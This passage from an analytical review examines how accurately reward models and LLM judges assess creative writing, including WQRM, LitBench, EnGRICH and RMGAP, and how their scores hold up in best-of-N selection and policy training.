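The trained model's score also depends partly on patterns in DeepSeek-R1's writing. When Ren and colleagues rebuilt the test with responses by other models, the trained model's share of exact rankings was 76.0% for GPT-4o and 68.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompted 7-billion-parameter judge stayed at about 60% throughout. The trained model remained clearly ahead, but its lead shrank by about half on Gemini's text.

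### Does reasoning help?

The evidence looks contradictory mainly because "reasoning" covers three methods. A developer can ask an ordinary model to reason, train a model to copy another model's reasoning, or use reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that ends in the right verdict.

Reasoning before the verdict makes little difference. Thinking raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the WritingPreferenceBench sample by 2.3 points, which is within the margin of error, but lowered its average over all of LongJudgeBench. Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between a judge's reasoning ability and its accuracy. On LitBench, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, beat DeepSeek-V3 by one point.

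Training a model on reasoning copied from GPT-4.1 improves its verdicts, but less than training it on the verdict alone. Fein and colleagues' models trained on copied reasoning scored 72%, or 74% at the largest size, compared with 58–60% for small untrained models and 78% for a model trained to answer with one letter. Fein and colleagues suggest that the written reasons add noise, and their analysis of LLM judges' explanations gives this some support. Verdicts were 14.8 points more accurate when the explanation discussed the plot, but most of the other features they checked had almost no connection with accuracy.

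*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared copying with reinforcement learning on the same model. The researchers, including Rafailov, who also co-wrote LitBench, used four methods to prepare Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, to reason about pairs of Reddit stories.

| Preparation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| STaR (training on its own successful reasoning) | 60.7% |
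| Copying reasoning from Qwen3-32B | 64.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with GRPO | 83.2% |

STaR has a model write its own reasoning, discards the attempts that end in a wrong verdict, and trains the model on the rest. This works less well when there are only two possible answers. If a judge knows the answer for 20% of pairs and guesses on the others, it will be right 60% of the time, and two-thirds of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. GRPO also rewards lucky guesses, but it trains the judge away from wrong attempts too, and it samples new reasoning as the judge improves. Raychev and colleagues don't test which of these differences matters.

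The gain from reinforcement learning took time to appear. In a separate run with GRPO, accuracy was 59.7% at the start, 64.5% after 100 steps, 71.5% after 200 and 82.3% after 300. After only 100 steps, reinforcement learning would have seemed no better than copying.

Raychev and colleagues also tried to reduce position bias with a bonus, but as they point out, it had no effect. A correct verdict earned 1 point, plus a second point if most of the judge's attempts were right in both orders of the stories. This version of GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so doubling every reward in a group doesn't change the advantages. When six of eight attempts are correct, each of the six has an advantage of 0.58 whether it earns 1 point or 2. The jump to 83.2% must therefore have come from rewarding correct verdicts.

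So reasoning can be compatible with accurate judgement of stories, and Fein and colleagues' result was about copied reasoning, not reasoning in general. The 83.2% doesn't beat LitBench's 78%, because the two figures measure agreement with different things. Raychev and colleagues trained and tested the small judges on the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter model, which they call Gold, rather than on Reddit votes. Gold agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs. Its verdicts are easier to learn than votes, since they depend only on the text and not on who was reading Reddit that day.

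If the small judge agrees with Gold on 83.2% of pairs and Gold agrees with the votes on 79%, the judge could agree with the votes on anywhere from 62% to 96% of pairs. If the judge disagreed with Gold equally often whether or not Gold matched the votes, the figure would be 69%, which is lower than for Fein and colleagues' trained models.

At every size tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, judges that reasoned were also more accurate than judges that only gave an answer. But Raychev and colleagues trained the reasoning judges with GRPO and trained the others to copy the correct letter, so the advantage could come from the training method. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers would need to train both kinds of judge with GRPO on readers' own choices, then test them on the choices of readers who weren't in the training data. When Raychev and colleagues used their judges as rewards,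 the ones that only gave an answer usually ranked higher.

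## How well does a trained model judge datasets it was not trained on?

WQRM was trained on professional edits and the LitBench model on Reddit votes. Both do well on held-out pairs from their own sources, with WQRM scoring 72.6% on LAMP-test and the LitBench model scoring 78% on LitBench. Most developers would use such a model on other text, such as advertising copy or the output of a newer language model, so accuracy on unfamiliar datasets is a better guide to its usefulness.

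Fein and colleagues report in an appendix how their best model did on all five WQ datasets, so readers can compare the two models on nearly the same pairs. The paper's entry counts differ from the benchmark's by at most four per dataset.

| Model | Training data | LAMP-test | Synthetic Mirror | Art or Artifice | Style Mimic | LM Arena | LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WQRM | Professional edits (LAMP) | **72.6** | 99.8 | 80.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 | – |
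| LitBench model | Reddit votes | 47.8 | 50.2 | 47.2 | 66.8 | 53.8 | **78** |
| *EnGRICH*, 12 billion | Mixed preferences, 10% from LitBench | – | – | – | – | 65.2 | **69.6** |
| Skywork | General preferences | 54.2 | 90.3 | 68.1 | 34.0 | 55.8 | – |
| o3 | None for this task | 41.4 | 67.7 | 85.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 | – |

Bold marks a test that shares its source with some of the model's training data.

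The LitBench model scores 11 to 31 points lower on text from outside Reddit. Its average on WQ is 53.1%, about the same as GPT-4o with five examples in the prompt. WQRM averages 74.7% on the four datasets it wasn't trained on, slightly higher than its score on LAMP-test. Models usually do worse on unfamiliar data than on their own, and WQRM's higher average comes mostly from its results on Synthetic Mirror.

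WQRM's score on LitBench would be the most useful result to have, but no one seems to have published a test of WQRM on either LitBench or WritingPreferenceBench. The seven reward models in *Beyond Correctness* include neither WQRM nor the LitBench model. The closest substitute is StoryRMB, which includes some Reddit stories, and WQRM did no better than guessing on it. This suggests that WQRM would also score poorly on LitBench, but StoryRMB contains mostly AI stories, so the result may not carry over.

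### WQRM on four unseen datasets

Chakrabarty and colleagues claim "strong generalization on four out-of-distribution test sets". The four datasets differ from WQRM's training pairs to very different degrees.

| Dataset | What it shares with the LAMP training pairs | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Paragraph length, material from *The New Yorker*, two of the three AI writers | An acclaimed author wrote the better text from scratch |
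| Art or Artifice | Material from *The New Yorker* | Older AI writers, much longer texts, expert rankings |
| Style Mimic | Paragraph length | People wrote both texts |
| LM Arena | Some AI text | Chatbot users' requests and votes, widely varying length |

Of the four datasets, Synthetic Mirror is the least new to WQRM. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all of its imitations and about two-thirds of the AI paragraphs in LAMP. WQRM was therefore trained on several hundred paragraphs by each model, always as the worse text in a pair. Its 99.8% accuracy on Synthetic Mirror shows that it can recognise the same two models' prose when the other text is by Alice Munro instead of an editor. Researchers would need new imitations by models that contributed nothing to LAMP to test whether this carries over to other AI writers.

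WQRM's accuracy also has to be judged against what a model could achieve without the same training. The LLM judge o3, which was given none of LAMP's edits, matched or beat WQRM on three of the four datasets.

| Dataset | Distinct pairs | WQRM | o3 | WQRM's lead | 95% margin on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | 560 | 99.8 | 67.7 | 32.1 | ±3.9 |
| Art or Artifice | 72 | 80.6 | 85.4 | −4.8 | ±12.2 |
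| Style Mimic | 150 | 67.3 | 67.5 | −0.2 | ±10.6 |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | 51.0 | 59.6 | −8.6 | ±3.1 |

The margins assume that the two models' results are uncorrelated. If both models tend to get the same pairs right, the true margins are narrower. Even at a correlation of 0.5, the margin on Art or Artifice would be about ±9 points, so o3's lead of three or four pairs there could easily be luck.

The samples are large enough to show that WQRM is better on Synthetic Mirror and o3 is better on LM Arena, but too small to show which model is better on the other two datasets. Across all four, WQRM leads by 4.6 points, with a margin of error of ±4.2. Without Synthetic Mirror, it trails by 4.5 points.

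WQRM generalised better than chance to three of the four datasets. Its intervals on Art or Artifice (roughly 71% to 90%) and Style Mimic (60% to 75%) lie well above 50%, and only its result on LM Arena is indistinguishable from guessing. Calling this generalisation "strong" is harder to defend, because authorship alone can explain the result on Synthetic Mirror and much of the result on Art or Artifice. Only Style Mimic gives clear evidence that what WQRM learned from edited AI prose carries over to human writing.

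### The LitBench model on the same pairs

The LitBench model also has its highest accuracy on Style Mimic, where it chose the acclaimed author over the student 66.8% of the time, half a point less than WQRM. The two models were about equally accurate on these short literary passages by people, even though the LitBench model learned from Reddit upvotes on stories averaging 550 words and WQRM learned from professional edits of AI paragraphs.

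The same is true of several prompted judges. Five systems, including o1 and GPT-4o with five examples, scored between 66.8% and 68.7% on Style Mimic. With 150 pairs, the scores could be close by chance. Most of the systems may also fail on the same pairs, perhaps because some students wrote the better paragraph and the label is wrong. Comparing the systems' verdicts on each pair would show whether their errors overlap, and a few readers could then judge the pairs that most systems got wrong.

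The LitBench model's results are consistent with guessing on three of the other datasets, with intervals of 46% to 54% on Synthetic Mirror, 44% to 52% on LAMP-test and 36% to 59% on Art or Artifice. On LM Arena it scores 53.8% (±2.2), slightly better than chance. WQRM scores 2.8 points lower there, a gap too small to show that training on Reddit votes prepares a model to predict chatbot votes better than training on professional edits does.

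Fein and colleagues say the WQ datasets are quite unlike LitBench because they record preferences over edited drafts, largely of AI-generated text. Of these datasets, only LAMP-test has edited drafts, but they seem right about the AI text. The LitBench model was trained on stories posted before 2023, nearly all of which people must have written, so it had no chance to learn how readers respond to chatbot prose.

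The results on Synthetic Mirror and Style Mimic support this explanation. The two datasets differ mainly in whether a language model or a student wrote the imitation, and the LitBench model scored 16.6 points lower (with a margin of about ±9) when a language model wrote it. Paragraph length and the labelling rule can't explain this drop, because they are nearly the same in both datasets.

The LitBench model's 50.2% on Synthetic Mirror could mean that it is unable to judge AI prose, or that it predicts fairly accurately what Reddit's readers would choose. In the study that compared MFA-trained and general readers, the general readers picked prompted AI imitations over human ones about 57% of the time. A model that matched their choices would score only about 43% when the label always favours the human. No readers have voted on Synthetic Mirror's pairs, so both explanations remain possible.

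The appendix also omits a baseline, the WQ scores of the same Llama model before Fein and colleagues trained it on Reddit votes. If a prompted Llama already scored 67% on Style Mimic, the training added nothing there, but if it scored 50%, the model learned something from the votes that carries over to published literature.

### General reward models

Skywork scored 93% on RewardBench and 60.5% on WQ. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that reward models built for instruction-following don't judge writing quality well without further training.

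Part of the 32.5-point drop comes from disagreement among readers about prose, because of which no model could be expected to reach 93% on LAMP-test or LM Arena. But Skywork's 54.2% on LAMP-test is barely above chance and far below the roughly 80% that seems possible given the writers' rankings.

Whether Skywork and the LitBench model favor acclaimed prose depends on what it is compared with. On Style Mimic, Skywork picked the student's imitation over the acclaimed author's original in 66% of pairs, while the LitBench model picked the original in about the same share. Both are scalar models with about 8 billion parameters, so the difference probably comes mainly from their training data. On Synthetic Mirror, where the alternative is AI writing, Skywork favored the acclaimed prose and the LitBench model did not, which put Skywork 40 percentage points ahead.

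A high score on a general test may even be a poor sign for how well a reward model judges writing. Li and colleagues list scores for six publicly available reward models on LitBench, LM Arena and RewardBench 2, a newer test that covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and precise instruction-following. Across the six models, LitBench and LM Arena scores have a correlation of 0.80, while RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of −0.70 with LM Arena and −0.57 with LitBench. UltraRM-13B, for example, had the second-lowest score on RewardBench 2 (53.1%) but the highest on LitBench (69.8%).

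Six models are too few to establish a trend, and leaving out one or two could change these figures a lot. Still, a developer who picked the model with the highest RewardBench 2 score would have chosen the one that ranked third of the six on LitBench and fourth on LM Arena. Testing the models on a small sample of labelled pairs from the intended use would probably be a better way to choose.

Xia and colleagues found that reward models tended to do better on StoryRMB when fluency set the best story apart from the others. This suggests that models that learn to reward fluent answers in general training can also use fluency to judge fiction, but this is of little help when all four stories are fluent and only one is original.

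### When the right answer depends on the request

The datasets so far assume that one of two texts is better, whoever is reading. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, test whether a reward model changes its ranking when the reader wants something different. Their benchmark has 1,097 items in four fields, one of which is writing. They built each item in four steps:

1. They took a prompt from an existing benchmark. The writing prompts come from WritingBench and WritingPreferenceBench.
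2. Language models wrote four responses in clearly different styles. Each style sets a level from one to five for formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure.
3. A language model read all four responses and wrote four new prompts, each of which made a different response the right one.
4. Language models paraphrased each new prompt twice, to test whether a change of wording would alter the ranking.

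In one item, the four responses define armed robbery. The terse, highly formal response is correct when the prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and the chatty one is correct when the prompt asks for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers.

WQRM takes only the text as input, not the request, so we can work out its result on such a test without running it. If it scores the formal definition above the chatty one, it will be right under the legal prompt and wrong under the workshop prompt. The same happens with every pair of responses, so however well it judges style, its pairwise accuracy must be exactly 50% (barring ties), and it must pick the best of four exactly 25% of the time.

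| Model | Pairwise accuracy, writing | Best of four, writing |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | 67.7% | 45.2% |
| URM, Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 44.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier | 62.4% | 36.9% |
| Any scorer that ignores the request | 50% | 25% |

The models clearly respond to the request, but none does so reliably. Across all four fields, the highest pairwise accuracy among 24 model configurations was 70.0%, and the highest best-of-four accuracy was 49.3%. Zhou and Li take the gap as a sign that good pairwise accuracy doesn't necessarily carry over to picking the best of several texts. Much of the gap is expected, though, because picking the best of four texts is harder than picking the better of two. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge that prefers the best text to each of three equally good rivals 70% of the time picks it from all four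 only about 44% of the time, so 49.3% is slightly better than the pairwise figure would suggest.

When Qwen2.5-7B graded each writing response separately, its pairwise accuracy was 33%. Zhou and Li count a pair as correct only if the right response gets a strictly higher score, so a tie counts as an error. A judge that often gives two responses the same grade can therefore fall far below 50%, and the 33% doesn't necessarily mean that Qwen2.5-7B preferred the wrong text.

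Paraphrasing a request also changed how the models ranked responses. Skywork-V2 put the four responses in the same order under all three wordings of a request 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that wrote out its ranking of all four, did so only 16% of the time. The two models had almost identical pairwise accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference in consistency.

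Language models wrote the prompts and responses in *RMGAP*, and two other models reviewed them, with a third settling disagreements. The researchers inspected a random 20% by hand, but the dataset contains no human preferences. A correct answer therefore means that a response fits a described style, which is only part of what a reader means by good writing.

Even skill at judging how well a text fits a request doesn't always carry over from one dataset to another. On *RMGAP*'s writing items, Skywork-V2 beat Qwen2.5-7B by five points. On WEval, Ren and colleagues' test of compliance with instructions, a prompted Qwen2.5-7B beat the same Skywork-V2 model by about 16 points on exact rankings. The two studies used Qwen in different ways, which may account for some of the reversal.

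### A mixed training set

*EnGRICH*'s training set is broader than LAMP or LitBench. Its 60,000 pairs cover general assistance, mathematics, code, safety, instruction-following and writing, and 6,000 of them come from LitBench's training set. The judge was therefore trained on some LitBench data, although not on the test stories. LM Arena is not among the listed training sources.

Li and colleagues trained the same base model, Gemma 3 12B, in several ways, which shows what the data and the method each contributed.

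| Training | LitBench stories included | LitBench | LM Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.0 | 59.6 |
| Imitating human critiques | No | 63.8 | 61.5 |
| Rewarding agreement with human reasons | No | 65.8 | 61.6 |
| Rewarding correct verdicts | Yes | 66.7 | 61.9 |
| *EnGRICH* | Yes | 69.6 | 65.2 |

*EnGRICH* gained more on the unfamiliar dataset, LM Arena (5.6 points), than on the familiar one, LitBench (2.5). The smaller judge, based on Qwen3 4B, shows the same pattern, with gains of 5.7 and 2.9 points. However, LM Arena resembles much of the training mixture, because its pairs also consist of two chatbot responses to a user's request. A tenth of the mixture consisted of Reddit stories, and the rest looked more like LM Arena than like LitBench.

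The two methods that used only human critiques, without any LitBench stories, lowered accuracy on LitBench. Imitating critiques lowered it by 3.3 points, which is probably too much to be chance. The critiques concern general, coding, scientific and multilingual responses, so imitating them may have taught the judge standards that don't suit fiction.

*EnGRICH*'s advantage is less secure on LitBench than on LM Arena. Gemma trained with direct preference optimisation, a simpler method that uses preferred and rejected outputs, scored 69.3% on LitBench, less than half a point below *EnGRICH*, but only 61.8% on LM Arena.

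A specialised model is still more accurate than a broadly trained one on the kind of text it specialises in. The LitBench model beats the larger *EnGRICH* judge by about 8 points on Reddit stories and trails it by about 11 on LM Arena. The comparison suggests that broader training somewhat reduces accuracy in the specialised model's domain, but the two models also differ in size, base model and method, and the LitBench model was trained on seven times as many stories.

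### Award-winning authors above AI models

Another argument for generalisation comes from a version of WQRM that Chakrabarty and colleagues retrained with 180 human paragraphs, each scored 10.0 or 7.5 according to its author's standing. On 50 writing tasks from Style Mimic, this version scored texts by award-winning authors well above those by the language models. The researchers argue that it must have generalised, because it had seen only five award-winning authors in training.

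However, the researchers chose the five authors from Style Mimic, which also supplied the 50 test texts. Some of the test texts may therefore be by authors whose work the model had learned to score 10.0. The researchers don't say how many, or give separate scores for authors the model hadn't seen. The model trained on 20 paragraphs by each of the five authors, so it could have learned some of their individual habits.

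The original WQRM, which was trained on no award-winning prose, already ranked acclaimed authors above imitations by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in nearly every Synthetic Mirror pair, so the retraining didn't create this basic order. But the fixed scores could account for the size of the gap and the students' high position.

The newest language models scored higher when the prompt described the content in about 180 words instead of 30. This is not clear evidence that the scores track quality, even though the comparison involved no human-written text. The detailed prompts described a human author's paragraph and were half to three-quarters as long as the paragraph the model had to write. They may have improved the writing by supplying better ideas, or just made it resemble human prose more closely.

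Two further experiments could separate these possibilities. Researchers could train the model with one author left out at a time and score only that author's texts. They could also swap the labels, giving students 10.0 and award-winning authors 7.5. If the authors still scored at least as high as the students after the swap, the model would have learned something about their prose that didn't come from the labels. If the order flipped, the ranking of the two groups would mostly come from the labels. Training on some published human writing with low scores would also help, because the 180 added paragraphs included no example of a person writing badly from scratch.

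### Why accuracy falls on new data

The best-supported explanation is who wrote the texts. The LitBench model's score drops sharply from Style Mimic to Synthetic Mirror, even though the two datasets are nearly the same in text length and kind of label, and Skywork's score rises just as sharply. A model's training seems to determine how it treats AI prose, and this can outweigh anything it has learned about good and bad writing.

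The kind of label a model was trained on explains less about its performance on new datasets than one might expect. The LitBench model was trained on votes, but it does better on Style Mimic, where nobody voted, than on LM Arena, where every label is a vote. WQRM learned from implicit labels but did well on Art or Artifice, where experts ranked the stories, although half of the test pairs there contain one human story and one AI story.

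Length alone can't explain the LitBench model's poor results, since it judges short paragraphs written by people well. The evidence on length is mixed for WQRM, which did well on the long stories in Art or Artifice and badly on the stories in StoryRMB, but those datasets also differ in their authors and labels. LM Arena's responses range from about 100 to 2,000 words, so researchers could sort WQRM's existing results there by length and check whether it does better near 200 words, the length of the text it trained on.

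Genre is even harder to isolate, because none of the comparisons here changes the genre while keeping the readers and authors the same. LLM judges' scores on WritingPreferenceBench vary between genres by more than chance would explain, so a move from fiction to advertising could plausibly hurt a trained model's performance too.

A difference in readers could plausibly explain WQRM's result on LM Arena, where the voters may not share the standards of LAMP's editors. *EnGRICH*, which takes the request as input and was trained on more general preferences, scores 14 points higher, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters.

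The pairs of excerpts that both MFA-trained and general readers judged would allow a cleaner test, because the texts stay the same and only the readers change. If WQRM predicted the MFA-trained readers' choices and the LitBench model predicted the general readers', much of their failure elsewhere would reflect a difference in taste. If neither model predicted either group's choices, differences between readers would be a much less likely explanation.

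## Do the scores hold when they are used to choose or train new text?

Every accuracy figure so far comes from reward models scoring existing pairs of texts. In practice, the scores determine which texts are kept, and a text can be kept because it is good or because the model overrates it.

Suppose a reward model is used to choose among 20 drafts, and that the drafts' quality and the model's scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. Such a model picks the better of two random drafts two-thirds of the time. The highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, but the quality of that draft is only half as far above its mean, at about the 82nd percentile. A perfect scorer would pick a draft at about the 97th percentile. Going from 20 drafts to 40 would raise the quality of the reward model's pick by only another 0.15 standard deviations.

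This calculation assumes that the reward model's errors are random. Under that assumption, best-of-N selection always helps, although the winning draft's score overstates the improvement. If the model systematically overrates some habit, such as ending on a solemn aphorism, it will rank drafts with that habit too high, and a larger N can make the choice worse. Finding out which happens in practice requires readers to judge the drafts.

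### The best of twenty edits

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested whether scores could be used to choose among edited paragraphs. They trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on LAMP's edits to revise a draft in three steps: list the phrases that need work, rewrite each one, and put the new versions into the paragraph. In one training example, about an ultrasound scan, a sentence in which the narrator squeezes Lila's hand is marked as lacking detail, and the replacement adds that she is lying on a table.

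The original GPT-4o and Llama models wrote 50 first drafts each, from instructions for literary fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. The matching editing model then produced 20 revisions of every draft, and WQRM scored them. The researchers discarded revisions that scored below the draft, then kept the draft, a random revision and the highest-scoring revision. Nine professional writers recruited through leading American MFA programmes ranked these versions, with three writers for each set.

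| Version | Mean rank | Share of comparisons lost |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring revision | 1.58 | 29% |
| Random revision | 2.09 | 55% |
| First draft | 2.26 | 63% |

The last column follows from the ranks, because a text's rank is one plus the number of texts above it. (The mean ranks add up to 5.93, whereas strict rankings would give 6, so a few texts probably tied.)

The random revision makes this a good test because it separates the benefit of editing from the benefit of choosing. Editing improved the mean rank by 0.17, and choosing by another 0.51. The benefit of choosing may be larger than that, because the random revision apparently came from revisions that had already outscored the draft.

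Individual writers were also more likely to prefer the higher-scoring version when the score gap was larger. They preferred it 55% of the time when the two versions differed by 0.5 points or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than 3 points. Overall agreement was 66%, rising to 72.2% for gaps above one point. Agreement may not be able to go much higher, since two writers in the earlier LAMP ranking study would have agreed on roughly 61% of pairs.

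Chakrabarty and colleagues call WQRM well calibrated on this evidence. Strictly, calibration means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, and WQRM doesn't predict probabilities. They do show that a bigger gap between scores is more reliable. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 3 would mean a 95% preference, so one WQRM point equals less than half a point on that scale. The two highest-scoring revisions will often differ by a fraction of a point, which is weak evidence that one is better than the other.

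The selected revision had the best mean rank in every genre and for both language models, but its advantage was largest for fiction and for GPT-4o's drafts. The researchers suggest that this is because WQRM's training data were mostly fiction and contained no text by Llama. The claim about Llama conflicts with their own description of LAMP, in which Llama 3.1 70B wrote about a third of the paragraphs. Something else, such as weaker revisions from the Llama editing model, must explain the smaller advantage for Llama's drafts.

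In one published set, the draft is about a father who predicts his child's literary success. It describes "an embrace that spoke volumes" and calls the memory of the father's belief a compass. WQRM gave the draft 3.30, a random revision 4.43 and the top-scoring revision 6.84, and the writers ranked the three in the same order. The top-scoring revision drops both phrases and is about a third shorter than the draft. Those cuts may be why it is better, but one example can't show whether WQRM rewards good cuts or just short texts. A control that picked the shortest of the 20 revisions would have been easy to add.

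The writers also had much the same training as LAMP's editors. The trial is therefore good evidence that WQRM can choose text for readers with that training, but it provides little evidence about whether other readers would notice an improvement.

### The best and worst of 64 stories

Fein and colleagues tested their model's rankings on ordinary readers and got a much weaker result. They used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to generate 64 stories for each of 40 LitBench prompts and ranked them with their 8-billion-parameter scalar model. 46 crowd-workers in the United States and Britain compared the highest-ranked story with the lowest-ranked one, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. The workers chose the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time.

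This comparison should have been easy, because the two stories had the highest and lowest of 64 scores. Assuming a bell curve, those scores are about 4.7 standard deviations apart. If readers choose the top story only 56.4% of the time despite that gap, the model's scores would match a reader's choice between two random stories about 51% or 52% of the time. The same model's scores match the votes on 78% of Reddit pairs.

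Even the direction of the result is a little uncertain. The study collected between 400 and 520 judgements, and if they were all independent, the margin of error would be about ±4.5 points. But people judging the same pair read the same two stories, so their choices may be correlated. If they were about as correlated as general readers' choices on prompted AI text in the MFA study (κ = 0.08), the margin would be around ±6 points, and the interval would only just exclude 50%.

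Fein and colleagues take the study as confirmation that their model generalises to new AI stories. I think that is too generous, though the model's errors don't fully explain the low figure. General readers agree so little about prompted AI text that even a perfect predictor would often miss a single reader's choice. The 64 stories may also have been so similar that the best and worst hardly differed. Showing the crowd-workers some pairs twice, or adding a few pairs with an obvious difference in quality, would have helped to distinguish a poor ranking from indifferent readers.

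### Choosing among sixteen stories

Xia and colleagues instead had people rank all the candidates first. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two annotators ranked each set independently, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. Several reward models then each picked one story from every set, and the researchers compared these picks in pairs. The model whose pick ranked higher with the annotators won, and two models that picked the same story tied.

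The two StoryReward models, which the researchers trained for stories, chose the worse story in fewer than 30% of these contests. Two models picking at random would tie about 6% of the time and each lose about 47%.

The design has an advantage over LitBench's because one set of human rankings can test any number of reward models. But the contests measure only whether StoryReward does better than the other models. Several general reward models did worse than guessing on the same team's StoryRMB benchmark, so a model could beat them without choosing well. The average human rank of StoryReward's picks would show how well it chooses. A random pick from 16 would have an average rank of 8.5.

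The rankings may also be unreliable in the middle. Ordering 16 stories determines the result of 120 pairwise comparisons. The LAMP ranking study used sets of only three paragraphs, because four had proved too hard to rank in a pilot.

### From choosing to training

Training a language model with a reward model's scores changes what the language model writes, so the reward model soon has to score text unlike any it was trained on. Using the scores only to select text doesn't change the language model.

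Raychev and colleagues studied this with online direct preference optimisation (DPO). At each step, the policy writes two stories for a prompt and a judge picks one. An update then raises the probability of the preferred story and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. "Online" means the pairs always come from the current policy, whereas ordinary DPO reuses a fixed collection.

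Write π for the probability that the policy gives a story and π_ref for the probability under the frozen copy. With y⁺ as the preferred story and y⁻ as the rejected one, the loss is

L = −log σ(βΔ), where Δ = log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)).

This has the same form as the loss for LitBench's scalar model, with βΔ in place of the score gap, where β is a constant. The correction's strength is 0.5 at the start, when Δ is 0, and falls to 0.27 when Δ reaches 1/β, which is 50 at the study's usual setting of β = 0.02. If all of that increase in Δ came from one 500-token story, each token would have become about 10% more probable on average. A smaller β lets the policy move further before the corrections fade.

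The judge reads every pair in both orders, and the trainer discards the pair if the verdicts cancel out. A full run used about 90,000 prompts, which were meant not to overlap with LitBench's.

To follow progress, the researchers saved stories every ten steps and had a fixed reference judge compare them. This is Gold, the 32-billion-parameter model trained on LitBench's votes. They turned its verdicts into Elo ratings, in which the probability that policy A beats policy B is

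P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%.

### More accurate judges, weaker policies

The study compared judges that answer directly, trained to copy Gold's verdicts, with judges that reason first, trained through reinforcement learning. Policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings, even though the reasoning judges were more accurate at every size.

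| Policy size | Judge size | Direct judge's lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
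| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but the intervals cover only uncertainty in the comparisons. A second training run with the same settings might have produced different results.

Ratings could also jump between neighbouring snapshots. In a separate experiment, one policy's rating rose from 414 to 542 in ten steps, a change as large as the average lead in the table. But a single lucky snapshot can't explain the direct judges' advantage, because they still lead by 107 points on average when each run is summarised by its five best snapshots.

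Raychev and colleagues found the same mismatch within the training of one reasoning judge. They saved copies of the judge during training and used each to train a policy. The copy with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the final copy, which had 82.3%. They trained only one policy per copy, so I think the result is a reason to test earlier copies but too little evidence for a rule about when to stop training.

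A more accurate judge can give worse feedback partly because accuracy counts errors without regard to their direction. Raychev and colleagues show algebraically that two judges with the same error rate can move a policy in different directions if they are wrong about different pairs. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 20% of pairs. If one judge's errors are scattered, they largely cancel out over thousands of updates. If the other makes most of its errors by preferring stories with a dramatic first line, those errors add up, and the policy learns to write dramatic first lines.

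Training the policy also changes which pairs the judge compares. The accuracy figures come from stories by Reddit users, while policy training uses pairs of AI stories, which become less like the Reddit stories as the policy learns. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that a reasoning judge may learn arguments that lead to the right verdict on familiar stories but fail on unfamiliar ones, because its reasoning was never checked when the judge was trained.

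The study does not show that reasoning itself is harmful, because the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods. When the researchers used untrained 4-billion-parameter judges as rewards, the reasoning version produced a higher peak (542) than the non-reasoning version (476).

### How much depends on the reference judge

All these ratings come from Gold, which was trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories. Its training data included no human opinions of AI-written stories, and nobody has checked how well its ratings match readers' opinions of the stories these policies write.

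Gold also resembles the direct judges. Like them, it answers directly and was trained by the same method, and it belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the smaller judges. If such similar judges share biases on unfamiliar text, policies trained with the direct judges would score well with Gold for reasons unrelated to readers. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility and propose comparing Gold's verdicts on stories the policies wrote late in training with those of the untrained model Gold started from.

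In a small test, another judge, the much larger Qwen3-235B, compared the best snapshots from two settings on 40 prompts each. Both settings used a 4-billion-parameter policy.

| Judge size in training | Wins for the direct judge's policy | Win rate implied by Gold's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 68% |
| 14 billion | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 82% |
| Both | 42 of 80 (52.5%) | 75% |

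The researchers call the result inconclusive, with an interval of 42% to 63%, and it does not show which policy is better. But it does suggest that the direct judge's policies have a smaller lead under the second judge than under Gold. If the second judge shared Gold's preferences, those policies should have won about 60 of the 80 comparisons, according to the last column, which is calculated from the peak leads. They won 42, far too few for bad luck to explain. Either at least one of the two judges is responding to something other than quality, or the two judges reward different qualities.

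I still think accuracy on a fixed test isn't enough to decide which judge to train with. The claim that direct judges are better to train with needs confirmation from readers, and a few hundred human comparisons of the saved stories would help a lot.

### Other training runs

Two further projects from 2026 used writing rewards to train language models and reported gains on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing tasks. A language model writes criteria for each task, and a specially trained model scores the responses. Literature and art is one of the six fields the tasks cover, and the others include finance, law and education.

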